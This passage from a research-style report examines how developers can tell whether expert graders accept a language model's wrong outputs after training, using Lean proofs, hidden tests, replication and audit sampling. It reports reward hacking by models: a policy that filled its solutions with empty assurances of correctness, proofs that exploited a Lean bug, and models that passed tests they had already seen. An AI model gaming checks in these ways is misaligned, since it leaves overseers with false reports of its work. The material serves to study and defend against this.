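| Made by an early checkpoint | 10 | 20% |
| Made by the current checkpoint | 20 | 40% |

Developers who used only planted errors would conclude that the expert misses one error in ten. They could repeat the test throughout training and get the same reassuring result, because the planted errors would never change. Only the last row reflects any effect of training on the policy's mistakes.

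Developers should report the experts' detection rate separately for wrong outputs that the automatic grader accepted. Training rewards those errors, and experts could miss most of them even if their overall detection rate is high. Developers should also read the experts' reasons for rejecting outputs with the right final answer, because an expert may have correctly objected to faulty reasoning.

This test works only for problems with known answers, which tend to be shorter and tidier than a treatment plan or a research report. For open-ended work, specialists could check the current checkpoint's outputs without a time limit, and developers could then plant errors in them. The writing would still have the style that training produced, although a person would have chosen the errors.

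## Outcome checks that do not depend on the expert's opinion

Developers can measure how often experts miss a policy's errors on problems with known answers, but few of the questions people ask a language model have known answers. Developers can often find out whether an output was right in other ways, such as running a program or waiting to see what happens. Such a test is an outcome check if its result doesn't depend on how the output reads.

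The table lists five outcome checks, from the most direct measure of correctness to the least. The results of later checks depend more on other factors, such as luck or whether anyone notices a failure.

| Outcome check | Usual delay | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Minutes for a short program, months for a famous theorem | Making sure the formal statement is the right one | A proof of the wrong statement |
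| Hidden tests | Seconds to minutes | Writing good tests | Failures on inputs nobody tried |
| Replication | Days to months | Doing the work again | Faults that both attempts share |
| Carrying out a plan | Weeks to years | Skilled labor | Whether the plan or its execution was at fault |
| Later events | Weeks to years | Little, if records already exist | Errors nobody noticed |

### Machine-checked proofs

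Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so persuasive writing has no effect on the result. These checks have become cheap for small tasks. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,007 short programs that already had formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 of the resulting theorems, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each.

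Larger proofs take much longer. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean proof of a famous theorem about three-dimensional shapes. The main work took just over two weeks, after months of preparation. AI subscriptions and rented servers cost about $25,000, not including the engineers' and mathematicians' time.

People must still check that the formal statement means what it should. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (roughly, a closed and bounded set of numbers) has a highest value. That is, there is a point x in the set such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every other point y. If a translator swaps the order of "there is" and "for every", the statement becomes "for every y there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)". This is trivially true, because x can be y itself.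 Lean would accept a proof of it, and anyone who read only the verdict would think the real theorem had a proof.

Specialists make such mistakes even when they are careful. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean by hand, and reviewed each translation in depth. AI models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11 of them. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), automated checks of five widely used collections and their variants found 398 defects that a machine could certify, including theorems with counterexamples.

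When experts re-grade proofs written in ordinary language, checking their grades with Lean can also mislead, because the Lean version may not follow the original argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a wrong argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted the result. A developer who used Lean's result as the gold label would record the wrong argument as correct and count an expert's rejection of it as an error.

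OpenAI has a written version and a Lean version of its proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. Bastounis and colleagues found that an estimate in the written version is stronger than its counterpart in Lean. The theorem is proved, but Lean has not confirmed every step of the written argument. Similarly, Lean would have exposed the error in the First Proof solution that OpenAI later withdrew only if the translation into Lean had kept the faulty step.

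### Hidden tests

A hidden test suite runs a program on inputs that its author has not seen. This usually takes seconds or minutes, but it can only reveal failures on the inputs in the suite. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real programming tasks from open-source projects. About a quarter of the code changes that passed every hidden test still behaved wrongly on at least one other input.

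A specification that covers every input would solve this problem, but someone has to write it. When a model wrote its own specifications, only 56% passed an audit. The rest usually failed because they covered only part of the required behavior.

Extra tests find more errors but don't always settle which outputs are wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 code changes that had passed their original tests. Running all the tests written by the projects' developers exposed 68 wrong changes. Another method, which generated new inputs and compared each change with the human solution, flagged 260 changes as suspicious. People examined 77 of these and judged 22 wrong, four correct and 51 uncertain, so anywhere from 29% to 95% of the 77 could be wrong.

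Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. If an expert accepts such a solution, an AI developer who relies on the tests will wrongly count the acceptance as a false positive. Before concluding that training has misled the experts, AI developers should have someone review a sample of the solutions that experts accepted and the tests rejected.

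Even a program that works may not be good enough to use. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a study by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Four maintainers, who decide what code enters an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed automated tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had already adopted, so METR adjusted the results for this strictness. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

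Some of their objections were about style. Others were that the change didn't fix the problem or broke other code. These verdicts are expert opinions, so they can't serve as an outcome check. They are still a good reason to keep experts involved when tests are available, because tests measure only part of what makes code useful.

### Replication

Replication suits outputs such as a data analysis or an experimental result. Another team repeats the work and sees whether it gets the same answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training for their critique of Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, they found that the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, which nobody would have noticed by reading a few arguments. Their repaired runs took about three days each on eight specialized processors.

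But repeating a procedure exactly also repeats its mistakes. The code in that experiment would have shortened the stories in every rerun until someone inspected the policy's input. A team that writes its own code or collects new data is less likely to repeat the original mistake. This takes more work, and if the results differ, someone has to find out which team was wrong.

### Carrying out research ideas

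When an output is a plan, the obvious test is to carry it out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, did this with research ideas about language models. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from human researchers and from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, without being told where it came from. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours. Expert reviewers then rated the finished projects, also without knowing the source.

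These are the average ratings for effectiveness, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Source of the idea | Expected, before the work | Judged from the results |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human researchers | 4.83 | 4.78 |

On average, experts were about right about the human ideas and much too optimistic about the AI ones. The AI ideas' ratings fell significantly more than the human ideas' ratings on all four measures that both studies used. After the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas scored lower than the human ones, but with only 43 ideas the difference was not statistically significant, so this study does not establish that the AI ideas were worse.

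The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before the work was done, many reviewers assumed that a method would succeed and judged how interesting that would be. Afterwards they could see whether it had succeeded, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. In six of the AI projects, researchers replaced a proposed human study with automatic evaluation to save time and money. Leaving out those projects did not change the main result.

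This study tests expert foresight. Si and colleagues did not compare ideas from before and after reinforcement learning, so the AI system's ideas may have seemed too promising for reasons unrelated to any reward. The later ratings are also opinions, although the reviewers had experimental results and code to examine. But the study does show that if developers used experts' first impressions of research plans as gold labels, a policy that learned to write plans like these could appear better than it was.

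The delay and cost make this check hard to use routinely. Labor cost about $2,700 per idea, at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, not counting computing and reviews.

### What happens after approval

Later events are the easiest evidence to collect, because organizations often record them anyway. For example, a software team may revert a change, which means removing it after adopting it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that wanted to double its output with AI. Changes per developer roughly doubled, while the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%.

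The share of changes that were reverts fell slightly, but it should have risen if the missing reviews had let many more serious errors through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. He et al. interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

This is much weaker evidence that reviewers were catching the errors that matter. Someone has to notice an error before reverting it, and an error that looks right to a reviewer may also look right to the people who use the program. A mistake in a calculation that runs once a year would not appear within two weeks. He et al. acknowledge that reverts and follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The AI tools also changed during the study, so the records can't isolate the effect of training.

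### Auditing accepted and rejected outputs

Developers can estimate how often experts accept wrong outputs by running an expensive check on a random sample, so they rarely need to check every output. Unlike planted errors, the mistakes in this sample come from the policy itself.

Suppose experts re-grade 1,000 outputs, accepting 800 and rejecting 200. Developers then run an outcome check on 200 of the accepted outputs and 100 of the rejected ones, chosen at random within each group. Of the accepted outputs they check, 30 are wrong, which is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 21%. Of the rejected outputs, 80 are wrong. The figures are invented, and they lead to these estimates:

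wrong outputs accepted: 0.15 × 800 = 120

wrong outputs rejected: 0.80 × 200 = 160

false positive rate: 120 / (120 + 160) = 43%

Experts miss three out of every seven errors, but a developer who audited only the accepted outputs would find that 15% were wrong and might conclude that experts miss only about one in seven. To calculate the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that experts accept, the developer would also need to count the wrong outputs that experts reject.

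Auditing only accepted outputs can also hide a large change between checkpoints. Here, the late checkpoint is the one from the example:

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted outputs | 500 | 800 |
| Wrong among them | 75 (15%) | 120 (15%) |
| Rejected outputs | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong among them | 450 (90%) | 160 (80%) |
| False positive rate | 75/525 = 14% | 120/280 = 43% |

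The accepted outputs look equally reliable at both checkpoints, although the false positive rate has tripled. Developers would still need to compare questions that the policy got wrong at both before concluding that training had misled the experts.

Most of the uncertainty in the late estimate comes from the accepted outputs. The interval of 11% to 21% alone allows a false positive rate from about 35% to 51%, so additional checks would be most useful on those outputs. Their cost depends on the task. At $1.20 per proof, 300 checks would cost $360, while carrying out 300 research ideas at the rates Si and colleagues paid would cost about $800,000.

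### Adding a few true answers to training

Outcome checks can also help during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a small Qwen model on school math problems. The same model also evaluated the answers. It received the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward depended on the probability it gave to "yes".

At first this worked almost as well as using an answer key, and accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. But when training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model's solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be right. Averaging the verdicts of four different models did not prevent the collapse.

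Rentschler and Roberts then gave the evaluator the true answers to a small share of the problems. Accuracy remained stable when that share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%. The policy did not receive these answers, so it could not tell which problems the evaluator had answers for.

Surprisingly, 1% was enough, perhaps partly because of how the reward worked. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to "yes". If the evaluator gives a wrong answer a 99% probability of being right, the reward is −0.01. If it has the true answer and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.1%, the reward is −6.9. GRPO normally divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, but Rentschler and Roberts did not. A few problems with true answers could therefore have affected training much more than problems where the evaluator accepted everything. If that is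 why 1% was enough, it might help less under ordinary GRPO.

The experiment involved no human experts, and school math is much easier to check than medical advice. The results are a good reason to include some outcome checks in the reward, but they don't show how many checks other tasks need or whether experts would have accepted the wrong solutions.

### When an outcome check becomes the target

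One objection is that a policy will learn to exploit an outcome check that supplies its reward, as happened with the two simple tests in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. Even proof checkers can have loopholes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that made unfinished proofs appear successful. At least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any similar loophole that increases their reward.

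Using an outcome check as a reward can still be worthwhile, as it was when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing all the dataset's tests. The closer a check is to what developers want, the less a policy can gain by passing the check without doing what they want.

But developers need to measure the result with different checks from the ones they use in training. They could use one set of tests as the reward and keep another for the audit, preferably written by different people. They must also keep the audit's problems out of the training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports evidence that models that had seen a well-known benchmark's problems during training were more likely to pass its tests. Even a secret audit gradually becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose between dozens of checkpoints, because they will tend to choose one that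 does well on it by chance.

Tasks whose outcomes are easy to check may not represent the rest. Browning and colleagues rated 207 papers by how hard their main theorems would be to translate into Lean. They translated 36 of the 40 easiest, but only three of the 56 at the middle level and none of the 74 above it. If experts rarely accepted wrong proofs of the easily translated theorems, this would be weak evidence about how often they accept wrong proofs of the others. The difference is probably larger between a short program and a treatment plan, whose results may take years to appear and depend on much besides the plan itself.

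Developers can reduce this problem by choosing the audit sample from all outputs before considering which are cheap to check. Some checks will then be expensive, and a few outputs may be impossible to check. Suppose that 20 of the 200 accepted outputs in the audit can't be checked and 30 of the others are wrong. Leaving out the 20 gives an error rate of 17%, but this assumes that experts judge those 20 as accurately as the rest. Without that assumption, the rate could be from 15% to 25%, depending on how many of the 20 are wrong.
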